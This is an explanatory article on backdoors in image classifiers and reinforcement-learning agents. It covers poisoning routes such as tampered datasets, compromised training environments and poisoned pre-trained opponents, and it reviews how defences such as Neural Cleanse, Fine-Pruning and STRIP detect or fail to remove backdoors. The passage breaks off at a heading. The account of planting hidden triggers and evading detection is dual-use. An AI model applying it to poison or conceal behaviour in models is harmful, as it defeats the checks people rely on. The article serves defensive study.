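# Backdoor defence in reinforcement learning without trusted data

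## Backdoors, reinforcement learning and what a defender can trust

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Otherwise the model works about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing raises no suspicion. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers, where many defences start from a clean set, a small collection of samples verified to be free of poisoning. The same threat exists in reinforcement learning, where agents such as game players, robot controllers and driving systems learn from reward. These agents rarely come with a clean set, and several defences for them rely on something else, such as a simulator or an assumption about how much of the data an attacker could have reached.

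### A backdoor in an image classifier

Suppose an attacker can add pictures to the training set of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes. The attacker stamps a small white square in the corner of a few hundred pictures and labels them all "ship". A network trained on the mixture learns the ten classes, but it also learns that the square means "ship", because that rule fits the altered labels perfectly. It then classifies a photograph of a dog with a white square in the corner as a ship. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this form of backdoor poisoning in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning.

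The attack that NIST counts as the earliest was narrower. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a traffic-sign detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. When the sticker was a yellow square, the detector misread 90.3% of the stickered stop signs. On clean signs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector. When Gu and colleagues put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Testing such a model on held-out images won't reveal the backdoor, because those images have no stickers on them.

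The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered, or $M/N$ when $M$ of $N$ samples are altered. The attack success rate is how often a triggered input produces the behaviour the attacker wants. For the classifier above, it is the share of non-ship test pictures that the model labels as ships once the square is added. A low poisoning rate can be enough for a high success rate. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports success above 50% for half of the ten possible target classes when the attacker altered 75 of the 50,000 training images (0.15%) and left every label correct.

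### Reinforcement learning

Unlike a classifier, which learns from correct answers, a reinforcement-learning agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (such as the pixels of a game screen or the readings of a robot's sensors), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the immediate result. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$.

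The policy, written $\pi$, is the function that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and it often gives a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each available action. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards in it is a trajectory. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in the episode, usually discounted:

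$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 37% of its original value. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Most algorithms also estimate a value function, which gives the return that an agent can expect if it starts from state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from there:

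$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right].$$

Training makes an action more likely when its outcome is better than the value function predicted for that state, and less likely when the outcome is worse. An attacker can exploit this by attaching a high reward to a bad action in states that contain the trigger. The ordinary learning algorithm will then teach the agent that action without any further interference.

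In the basic setting, the agent gathers its own experience, so its training data depend on its current policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from logged trajectories collected earlier using other policies, and never acts in the environment during training. Developers use it where trial and error would be slow, costly or dangerous.

### The attacker's two aims

Let $\pi_c$ be a cleanly trained policy and $\pi_b$ the backdoored one. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy in the ordinary environment, and $J_\delta(\pi)$ for its expected return in the same environment with the trigger present. The attacker needs the backdoored policy to pass for a clean one when there is no trigger:

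$$|J(\pi_c) - J(\pi_b)| < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a gap too small for the user to notice. With the trigger present, the attacker wants harm, and this can take two forms. An untargeted backdoor only makes the model perform badly, so the attacker maximises the gap $J(\pi_c) - J_\delta(\pi_b)$. A targeted backdoor forces a fixed output. If $\delta(s)$ is the state $s$ with the trigger added and $a^+$ is the action the attacker has chosen, the attacker maximises

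$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi_b(a^+ \mid \delta(s))\big],$$

the average probability that the agent takes $a^+$ when it sees the trigger. Where actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, *UNIDOOR* (2025) replaces this with the distance between the agent's action and the chosen one, which the attacker tries to make small.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) uses the targeted form and sets a stricter test of concealment. It compares the value functions of the two policies state by state, whereas the formula above compares only the return of whole episodes. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), an early attack on Atari-playing agents, gives a further condition, that the trigger should barely affect a clean policy. Without this condition, a white square that covered the ball in Pong would count as a backdoor, even though it would hurt any player's performance.

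The difference between targeted and untargeted backdoors matters to a defender because a targeted backdoor can succeed without reducing reward much. Rathbun and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent takes the attacker's chosen action $a^+$, whatever the consequences, and in some states that action may be nearly as good as the best one. The attack success rate for a targeted backdoor is then the share of triggered steps on which the agent takes $a^+$. An untargeted backdoor has no target action, so researchers usually report how far the return or the win rate falls.

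### Triggers on the observation and triggers in an opponent's moves

A perturbation trigger is a pattern stamped on the agent's observation, such as a pixel patch. The usual formula is

$$\tilde{s} = (1 - m) \circ s + m \circ \Delta,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies element by element, the mask $m$ is 1 at the positions that the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\Delta$ holds the values of the patch. In Atari experiments it is typically a few bright pixels in one corner of the screen. Outside a simulator the attacker has less freedom. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes printed triggers for a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and starts from the fact that an attacker can alter only part of what a robot senses. The robot's other readings stay out of reach.

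An opponent-action trigger leaves the observation alone. It is a sequence of legal moves by another agent in the same environment. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, built one for simulated two-player contests, among them a sumo match and a race to a finish line. The trigger was that the opponent stood still. Their backdoored policy imitated a hand-written rule that combined two separate policies: if the trigger has appeared, use the one that loses as fast as it can, and at all other times use the one that plays normally. The explicit "if" would be easy to spot in code, so Wang and colleagues recorded games that followed the rule and trained a single network to copy them. They chose a network with memory, since the agent has to go on losing after the trigger has passed. The victim's win rate dropped by 17% to 37% when the opponent used the trigger.

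No single frame of such a match contains anything foreign, so a filter that looks for odd pixels has little to detect. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats patch and sequence triggers in one framework, with a patch as a sequence one step long. The practical difference is still large, because a defender looking for a sequence has to search over the order of moves as well as their content.

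### Three routes into a policy

The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) divides backdoor attacks on control policies into those that manipulate the training process and those that poison the data. A three-way division is more useful for defence, because each attack route leaves the defender with different resources.

In offline reinforcement learning, an attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing or editing a dataset of logged trajectories that a developer then downloads and trains on. The attacker needs no access to the environment or to the training run, as Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *BAFFLE* by altering 10% of the records. The defender has all the records, the training code and the finished weights, but does not know which records to distrust. The defender may also have no environment to test the agent in, since developers often train on logs to avoid interacting with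 one.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent by tampering with its training environment. Rathbun and colleagues assume an attacker who has broken into the machine where training runs. After each episode, the attacker adds the trigger to a few observations and changes the matching rewards before the agent learns from them. Fewer than 0.05% of the observations needed poisoning. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attacker doesn't need to break in. The attack is built into a pre-trained opponent that a developer downloads to train an agent against. The opponent plays normally most of the time but occasionally makes the trigger moves. If the victim responds with the action the attacker wants, the opponent deliberately loses so that the victim collects the reward. With 3% of the training data corrupted, the trigger worked more than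 90% of the time at its peak and the victim's return fell by 80%. Every reward was correct under the rules of the game, so an audit of the reward function would have found nothing wrong.

The tampering can also sit in the software between the environment and the learner. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a backdoor hidden in the rollout buffer, which stores recent experience until the next update. Retraining from scratch with the same buffer code plants the backdoor again. In all these cases the defender has the weights, the training code and a complete record of training, but every trajectory in that record passed through the suspect part of the system.

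*PNAct* (2025) describes the usual way a user gets a ready-made policy from a third party. The user pays somebody to train a policy or downloads one, then either deploys it as it is or fine-tunes it first. The user then has the weights, or only the policy's answers if the supplier offers just a query interface. In the threat model of Wang and colleagues, the user can recognise suspicious program structure but cannot find a backdoor in a network's parameters. The training data usually stay with the supplier, and they might not help anyway. Another attack by Vyas and colleagues edits a sparse set of weights in a finished, clean policy and uses no training, validation or test data, so a policy can have a backdoor even if its original training data are clean. The user does normally have some version of the environment where the policy will work.

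### Four things a defender may trust

Chen and colleagues compare nine defences and list five as requiring clean data and four as not. These labels group together quite different needs. One of the five is a detector that needs a labelled collection of backdoor-free and backdoored agents to learn from. Their own method, one of the four, needs a simulator. The label "no clean data" is therefore not very informative unless we also know what the defender trusts instead, and there are four candidates.

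In the strict sense, a clean set consists of verified samples, which are individual records that somebody has checked. *TrojanWorld* (2026) describes a typical use in Fine-Pruning, an image-classifier defence that removes the neurons that stay dormant on benign inputs and then retrains the rest on trusted data. A person can check a picture by looking at the image and its label, but to check a step in a trajectory they would have to vouch for the state, the action and the reward together.

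A trigger-free environment is one that the defender can run and knows to contain no trigger. The defender can run an agent there and record its trajectories, called clean rollouts, in whatever quantity resources allow. These rollouts show what normal states look like, but they do not show that the policy is clean, since the attacker aims to conceal the backdoor by making $\pi_b$ earn a normal return there.

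A defender can also use a simulator with a sound reward to search for triggers, by trying out opponents' moves or patches and looking for one that makes the policy's return collapse. The simulator does not have to be free of triggers, and it must be able to produce the one the defender is looking for. Chen and colleagues work this way, and say that their method tolerates moderate errors in the simulator because it compares only short stretches of play. The defender still has to trust the reward. If the defender reuses the environment in which an attacker rewrote the rewards, the planted action scores as a success and the search misses it. The search would also miss a targeted backdoor whose chosen action lowers the return only slightly, even if the simulator's reward is sound.

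A reference model is one that the defender knows to be clean and can compare with the suspect model. The formulas for the attacker's aims include such a model, $\pi_c$, but a defender who had a clean policy of equal quality for the same task could simply deploy it. The defender is more likely to have a weaker one. The user imagined by Gu and colleagues may take the accuracy of a simpler, in-house model as the minimum for accepting an outsourced one, but a well-made backdoored model meets that minimum. Detectors that learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones need many references of both kinds. NIST says that one such method for classifiers needs thousands, and that its main limitation is the amount of computation required. For agents, each of those models would take a full reinforcement-learning run.

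## What clean samples do in image-classifier defences

A defender with enough trusted pictures to train a new classifier could discard the suspect one. Defences therefore assume a clean set too small for that, and *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) states this condition explicitly. Experiments often use 5% of the original training set, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. The defender also has the network's weights and can run or retrain it, but does not know the trigger or the target class. Defences use the pictures in different ways, and some also need correct labels.

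### Reconstructing the trigger

A backdoor gives the network a shortcut. One small patch is enough to move a picture of anything into the target class, whereas moving every picture into some other class takes a much larger change. In 2019 Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a detector on this difference. They go through the labels one at a time, treat each as if it were the attacker's target, and search for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to all the clean pictures. With a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$, as in the formula for a perturbation trigger, the search for label $y_t$ is

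$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\circ x + m \circ \Delta)\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 .$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean pictures, $f$ is the suspect network, and $\ell$ is the classification loss, which is small when the network outputs $y_t$. The last term sums the mask's entries to penalise large patches, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Gradient descent adjusts the mask and the pattern while the network's weights stay fixed. Among later implementations, *DF-LoGiT* (2026) uses 300 steps per label and $\lambda = 0.01$, while *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) adds a small penalty that favours compact masks over scattered pixels, and stops early once the network's confidence in the candidate label reaches 99%.

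This search places the patch on clean pictures. The patch has to work on pictures from all the other classes, which stops the search from settling on one that fools the network about only a single picture. Labels are needed only to leave out pictures that already belong to the candidate class.

The search produces one mask per label, and the defender then looks for a mask that is suspiciously small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the test. Let $L_i$ be the size of the mask for label $i$ and $\tilde{L}$ the median of these sizes. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of $|L_i - \tilde{L}|$, and the anomaly index of the smallest mask is

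$$\frac{|L_{\min} - \tilde{L}|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}} .$$

The constant puts the MAD on the same scale as the standard deviation of a normal distribution. Suppose ten labels give masks of size 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 60, 62, 64, 66 and 70. The median is 60 and the MAD is 4.5, so the smallest mask has an index of $48 / 6.67 \approx 7.2$. The usual cut-off is 2.0, which *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) also gives. The defender would conclude that the network has a backdoor whose target is the label with the mask of size 12. This works only if most labels have no backdoor, as Wang and colleagues assume, because an attacker who planted one for every label would shrink the median too.

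To repair the network, the defender stamps the reconstructed patch $(\hat m, \hat\Delta)$ on clean pictures, keeps their true labels, and retrains:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(y,\, f_\theta((1-\hat m)\circ x + \hat m \circ \hat\Delta)\big).$$

This step is called unlearning, and unlike detection it depends on correct labels. If the patch is on a picture of a dog, the network must be trained with the label "dog". A wrong label would teach the network a new mistake on the inputs the defender wants to fix.

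Recent tests of Neural Cleanse are less encouraging than the original ones. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained eleven CIFAR-10 classifiers with a BadNets backdoor, the patch attack of Gu and colleagues. They also trained a twin of each classifier in the same way but with only ten poisoned pictures, too few to install the backdoor. Neural Cleanse missed three of the eleven backdoors and raised false alarms on five of the eleven twins. Repairing those five twins lowered their accuracy by 2.7 points on average.

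An attacker can also design a backdoor that the search misses. The backdoor in *DF-LoGiT* responds only when two of three trigger parts appear together, so no single compact patch captures it. On a network for ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the search found large, dense masks that could force any label it tried, and the true target no longer stood out. Limiting the search to small masks didn't help, because the patches it then found did not activate the backdoor.

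### Pruning neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the observation that images containing the trigger activate neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary images. A defender can find these neurons without knowing the trigger by running the clean set through the network and recording each neuron's average activation. They then remove neurons one by one, starting with the least active, and measure accuracy on the clean set after each removal. They stop when accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

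Liu and colleagues saw three phases in pruning. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered pictures, so nothing changes. The next respond only to the trigger, so the attack success rate collapses while accuracy holds. Finally, the defender removes neurons that the network needs, and accuracy falls. In their 2018 tests, pruning until accuracy had dropped by 4% cut attack success from 99% to 0% for a face recogniser, from 77% to 13% for a speech recogniser, and from 98% to 35% for a traffic-sign detector. Attack success dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer had been pruned. The defender has no triggered pictures to test with, so they cannot tell when this happens and rely on pruning up to the accuracy limit to get past that point.

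Pruning fails if the backdoor sits in neurons that clean pictures use. Liu and colleagues built such an attack, then countered it by retraining the network on clean samples after pruning. This combination, called Fine-Pruning, reduced attack success to 0% in the best case, with a 0.4% loss of accuracy. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker edits the weights directly and avoids neurons with low activation on clean inputs. Attack success was still at least 81% after Fine-Pruning had reduced the network's accuracy by 5%. In the same experiment, backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning kept a success rate of 69% to 98%.

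Wu and Wang's Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), published in 2021, chooses which neurons to cut in another way. It shifts the neurons' weights slightly, in the direction that most raises the network's error on clean samples. A backdoored network fails under shifts that a clean one tolerates, and its wrong answers tend to be the target class. ANP learns a number between 0 and 1 for each neuron, chosen to keep the error on clean samples low both with and without the shifts, and cuts the neurons with the lowest numbers. It therefore uses clean samples to find neurons that are sensitive to weight shifts, whereas Fine-Pruning uses them to find neurons that are rarely active. Both steps of ANP need labels for the clean samples to compute the error.

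### Retraining on clean samples

Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean set, which contains no samples with the trigger. The defender hopes that the weights responsible for the backdoor will drift as the network adjusts to the clean samples, and that the link from trigger to target will fade because nothing reinforces it.

The weakness is that the network already classifies clean samples well, so its error on them is small and the weights hardly move. FT-SAM, which Zhu, Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a response to this. It combines fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that in its basic form solves

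$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\; \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(y,\, f_{\theta+\epsilon}(x)\big).$$

At each step, the method finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that most increases the error on the clean samples, then updates the weights to reduce the error at $\epsilon$-shifted weights. The updates are larger than in plain fine-tuning, and they move the weights further from the values the attacker left.

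Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, uses the clean set twice. The defender first briefly fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on it, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original network then trains on the same samples to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record where in the picture the intermediate layers respond most strongly. If fine-tuning has weakened the teacher's response to the trigger, this matching weakens the original network's response too. The teacher is only as clean as the fine-tuning made it, and the clean set is the procedure's only source of outside information.

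How well these methods work depends heavily on the attack. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, using clean samples equal to 5% of the training set. They counted a backdoor as removed when attack success fell to 5% or less. All three methods removed the BadNets patch backdoor in 11 of 11 runs. Against four attacks with more spread-out triggers, such as a faint overlay on the whole picture or an artificial reflection, they succeeded in 1 of 69 runs.

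Even the BadNets result did not hold on other networks. Xu and colleagues repeated fine-tuning on networks they had poisoned themselves with a similar patch, using the same learning rate, number of epochs and share of clean data. After fine-tuning, attack success averaged 37%, against 1.5% on the benchmark's networks. For NAD, the figures were 48% and 1.4%. The two groups of networks differed in how long and how fast the attacker had trained them, which a defender who downloads a finished model may not know.

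### Testing inputs as they arrive

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves the network alone. It is a test-time defence, meaning that it acts while the model runs and does not change the weights. When a suspect picture $x$ arrives, the defender makes $N$ blends of it, each with a different clean picture laid over the top, and feeds them to the network. Let $p_{n,c}$ be the probability that the network gives to class $c$ for the $n$-th blend. The defender computes the average entropy of the predictions,

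$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c},$$

which is high when the answers are uncertain and near zero when they are confident. A blend of a dog with a truck or a frog confuses a network, so ordinary pictures give a high $H$. If $x$ has a strong trigger on it, the network keeps answering with the target class whatever lies on top, and $H$ is low. The defender rejects inputs whose entropy falls below a threshold.

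STRIP uses clean pictures both as overlays and to set its threshold. To set the threshold, the defender runs the same procedure on known clean inputs and picks the entropy that only, say, 1% of them fall below. The overlays need no labels, but the method relies on the trigger still working when another picture half covers it. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP on ImageNet classifiers with a clean set of 1% of the data. Against a BadNets patch, it rejected 5.8% of clean pictures and still let the attack succeed 95.0% of the time. Against a trigger blended faintly into the whole picture, it reduced the attack success rate to 26.5%.

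### The jobs of the clean set, and one it cannot do

These defences use the clean set in three ways. It provides a reference for normal behaviour, showing which neurons stay idle or how uncertain the network is about a blend of clean images. It supplies correct labels for retraining. It also lets the defender measure accuracy before and after a repair to check that the repair has not ruined the network.

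| Defence | What the clean samples do | Are correct labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, detection | Provide the pictures on which to search for a patch | Only to set aside the candidate class |
| Neural Cleanse, unlearning | Give the right answer for pictures with the patch on | Yes |
| Fine-Pruning | Show which neurons are idle, set the stopping point, retrain the rest | Yes, except to rank neurons |
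| ANP | Show which neurons are fragile | Yes |
| Fine-tuning, FT-SAM, NAD | Supply the training signal | Yes |
| STRIP | Serve as overlays and set the entropy threshold | No |

Without triggered images, the defender cannot tell from any of this whether the backdoor is gone. Benchmarks can hide this problem. BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using the attack success rate on test images with the real trigger, which no real defender has. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that doesn't use attack success, a backdoor-free network on the BadNets task lost 6.4 points of accuracy to ANP instead of 2.5. In a separate set of fourteen poisoned networks, they let ANP prune until accuracy on the defender's own clean samples had dropped by two points. This removed the backdoor in three of the networks and left an average attack success rate of 51%.

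### Which clean samples

Most of the papers that introduced these defences took their clean set from the same source as the training data. Wei and colleagues asked what happens when the defender has to make do with something else. They held back 5% of each training set and poisoned 10% of the rest, using seven attacks in turn on two network designs. Then they ran seven defences: ANP, NAD, FT-SAM, plain fine-tuning and three newer methods (NPD, FST and SAU). Each defence received a clean set of the same size, 5% of the training data, drawn from one of five sources:

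- seen: clean pictures from the training set itself, which the experimenters could pick out perfectly because they knew which ones they had poisoned
- unseen: the pictures they had held back
- synthetic: pictures from a generative model
- brightness-shifted: pictures with a change of lighting that training had not included
- external: for CIFAR-10, shrunken pictures from ImageNet

Each run was repeated five times. Across all the defences, samples the network had seen in training preserved accuracy best, and accuracy fell as the samples became less like its training data. The figures for the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 show the size of the drop, as percentage accuracy on clean test images after the defence.

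| Defence | Unseen | Brightness-shifted | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 82.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.7 | 88.2 | 86.2 | 76.4 |
| FT-SAM | 90.2 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 79.7 |

Replacing unseen samples with external ones lowered accuracy by 12 points for plain fine-tuning, 6 for ANP, and between 3.5 and 9 for NPD, FST and SAU. Methods that change few weights lost less accuracy than those that retrain the whole network, as one would expect, since a retrained network also learns the peculiarities of the new samples. The attack success rate stayed below 3.3% in all these cases, so a defender who measured only that rate would have missed the loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder task with more classes, FT-SAM with synthetic samples reduced the success rate of BadNets to 0.04% but left the network only 15.4% accurate.

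Samples the network has already seen are not always best for removing a backdoor, though. Plain fine-tuning struggled against the blended trigger with seen samples and did better with unseen ones. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar pictures push the weights further from where the attacker left them. That fits the reasoning behind FT-SAM, but it also means that unfamiliar pictures reduce accuracy for the same reason they weaken the backdoor. The seen samples in this experiment were an ideal case, because a real defender would have to pick them out of a poisoned training set without knowing which pictures the attacker had altered.

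Wei and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, Guided Input Calibration. It alters each sample slightly, changing no pixel value by more than 0.1, until the suspect network classifies the sample correctly with more confidence. This brings the sample closer to the network's training data. With external samples, accuracy after plain fine-tuning rose from 76.4% to 85.1%, and attack success hardly changed. However, the method uses the suspect network to determine what a normal picture looks like, so the reference samples depend partly on the model being defended. That is reasonable as long as the backdoor doesn't affect how the network handles clean pictures, and Wei and colleagues found no sign of trigger patterns in the altered samples they checked.

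### How many clean samples

According to Xu and colleagues, the papers that introduced these methods used clean data equal to 10% of the training set for Neural Cleanse, 5% for NAD and FT-SAM, and 1% for ANP. The Fine-Pruning paper does not state the amount. Several of the papers vary the amount to show that the defence still works, but none tests its defence on a network without a backdoor to see what harm the defence does by itself.

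*TARE* applies the defence to both a poisoned network and a twin with no backdoor, then subtracts the twin's loss of accuracy from the poisoned network's. If both lose 2 points, the loss comes from running the defence and doesn't show how hard the backdoor was to remove. Xu and colleagues trained ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of each pair with a BadNets trigger on 5% of its training images, and varied only the amount of clean data given to the defence.

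| Clean data, as share of training set | Fine-Pruning: accuracy lost without a backdoor (points) | Fine-Pruning: backdoors removed | Fine-tuning: accuracy lost without a backdoor (points) | Fine-tuning: backdoors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

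In Fine-Pruning, the pruning breaks the backdoor with almost any number of clean samples, and the samples mainly serve to restore the accuracy lost to pruning. Fine-tuning at this learning rate needs the clean samples to remove the backdoor itself, and even a fifth of the training set was enough in only six cases out of ten. A defender who fine-tuned with 1% of the training set would have kept a nearly undamaged network with its backdoor intact, and its accuracy on the clean set would have looked reassuring.

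The experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of more samples and more training. The number of passes over the data was fixed, so a larger clean set also meant more update steps, and Xu and colleagues attribute much of the change in performance loss to those extra steps. The experiment also used only one trigger and small images. In a similar sweep on a seven-billion-parameter language model, with 250 to 4,000 clean examples, the performance loss varied between 7.5 and 14.4 points with no trend, which they attribute to instability in a single short run.

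Xu and colleagues' main finding concerns the accuracy check. For three of the sixteen attacks in BackdoorBench, the settings stop training before the learning rate has dropped, which leaves the poisoned networks undertrained. Fine-tuning then improves their accuracy, so the defence looks beneficial in the published tables. With one of these attacks, WaNet, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a twin with no working backdoor by 2.0 points. When they changed only the training schedule, fine-tuning lowered accuracy instead. A defender who measures accuracy on a clean set before and after a repair can be misled in the same way, since the result depends on how well the supplier had trained the model.

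### Backdoors that clean samples keep alive

Fine-tuning and distillation on clean data are both expected to make a backdoor fade because nothing in the data activates it. Lee and colleagues tested this expectation with ordinary distillation, where a new student network learns to copy a suspect teacher's outputs on clean pictures. The expectation held for conventional triggers. On ImageNet, a BadNets backdoor that worked 99.1% of the time in the teacher worked 0.1% of the time in the student.

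They then built a backdoor that clean pictures do activate. The attacker looks for a pattern that many natural pictures already have, such as similar-looking pixels in one corner or similar low-frequency content, and relabels the few per cent of training pictures that have it, without changing any pixels. At test time the attacker copies the pattern into any picture. The student's training pictures are all clean, but some naturally contain the pattern. On those, the teacher's output leans towards the target class, and the student learns to copy it. The attack success rate in the student was 96.2% for the corner version and 96.7% for the frequency version. In a second pair of networks, the rates were 94.8% and 99.0%.

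The clean set in this experiment supplies trustworthy images, but the student learns mostly from the outputs of the suspect model, which acts as its teacher. Lee and colleagues gave those outputs a weight of 0.7 in the student's training and the true labels a weight of 0.3. When they lowered the teacher's weight to 0.5, the attack's success rate in the second student fell from 94.8% to 52.5% for the corner version, but only from 99.0% to 94.8% for the frequency version.

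Defences that work directly on the suspect network were not consistently better. With a clean set of 1%, fine-tuning left the frequency backdoor at 99.8% success in a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and Fine-Pruning left it at 100%. The corner version dropped to 35.2% and 43.6%, respectively. In the smaller ResNet-18, fine-tuning reduced the frequency version to 3.0%, but accuracy fell from 68.2% to 54.7%. Fine-Pruning failed because it removes neurons that are idle on clean pictures, and the four channels that contributed most to the frequency backdoor were active on those pictures. They ranked between the 28th and 79th percentile of all channels, compared with the 1st to 21st for conventional triggers.

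These are vision experiments with digitally inserted triggers. The new backdoor isn't uniquely hard to remove, since a conventional blended trigger withstood fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning equally well at the same 1% budget. Whether the new backdoor survives distillation depends on which clean images the student is trained on. When Lee and colleagues distilled on fifty ImageNet classes that included the target, attack success in the student was 94.7% for the corner version and nearly 100% for the frequency version. Both fell to zero without the target class, though a student that is never shown a class is unlikely to predict it. A defender could not use this result, because they don't know which class to leave out.

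## Why learning by interaction yields no verified clean set

Image-classifier defences start from verified images, but an agent that learns by interaction has no equivalent. It generates its own training data as it learns, without correct actions to check that data against. An attacker may control the environment the data comes from, and the poisoned samples can be extremely rare. All these difficulties arise in the 2019 TrojDRL study, in which Kiourti and colleagues poisoned game-playing agents.

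### A poisoned Atari agent

Kiourti and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games, including Breakout. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of some training screens and set the rewards for those screens to favour the attacker's chosen action. They kept the altered rewards between −1 and 1, the same range as the ordinary normalised rewards. They poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

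The study considered two attackers. The strong attacker is an outsourced trainer, who can change the states, actions and rewards while the agent learns. The weak attacker can tamper only with the environment, which lets it control the agent's observations and rewards but not its actions, and the client can watch the whole training run. The results for Breakout give the average number of states before the agent lost a life.

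| Breakout agent | Trigger on every screen | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacker, targeted backdoor | 24 | 660 |
| Weak attacker, targeted backdoor | 26 | 621 |
| Untargeted backdoor | 20 | 741 |
| Clean training | 723 | 613 |

The ball hits the paddle about every 20 states, so a triggered agent misses roughly the next ball. Without the trigger, the agent lasts about as long as a cleanly trained one. The longer average survival times have standard deviations of 360 to 550 states, so the differences among them mean little.

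In Kiourti and colleagues' tests of TrojDRL, targeted agents took the attacker's action on 99% to 100% of triggered states in every game. When Vyas and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2025, the figure ranged from 27% to 100% across games, with Breakout near the bottom. The trigger still reduced the agents' scores by at least half in every game.

### The agent makes its own data

The pictures in CIFAR-10 stay the same whether the network that trains on them is good or bad. An agent's data change with the agent. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

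$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\rho$ gives the chance of each starting state and $P$ is the environment's rule for the next state. The policy $\pi$ appears at every step of the product, so each update to the policy changes which states turn up afterwards. A Breakout agent at the start of training soon loses the ball and sees an almost complete wall. A good agent spends much of its time on screens with half the bricks gone. If a defender had checked a few thousand states from the beginner's games, the set would contain none of those later screens.

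An agent retrained on outdated states could lose performance, as Wei and colleagues' classifiers did on unfamiliar pictures. The defender also cannot easily hold back a share of the training data. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use each batch of experience for one update and then discard it, so no training set remains unless somebody saved it.

This difficulty is milder for a policy that nobody intends to change. Its weights are fixed, so it keeps visiting the same distribution of states as long as the environment stays the same, and the defender can record new games from it. The problem returns if the defender repairs the policy, because the repaired policy plays differently and may reach states that nobody has checked.

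With a second player, the formula gains a factor for the opponent's policy. The supply-chain attack of Liu and colleagues, hidden in a downloaded opponent, works entirely through that factor, so data can be poisoned even if every move in them is legal. The trigger was four consecutive steps in which the opponent did nothing. An innocent player may also pause, so a defender cannot simply sort the frames into clean and poisoned ones. Training the victim against a variety of opponents did not remove the weakness.

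The attack's success rate varied widely, from 31% to 91%, across twelve combinations of game, learning algorithm and network, all with triggers at a rate of 3%. It exceeded 80% in only four combinations, all with a network that had memory.

### No state comes with a correct action

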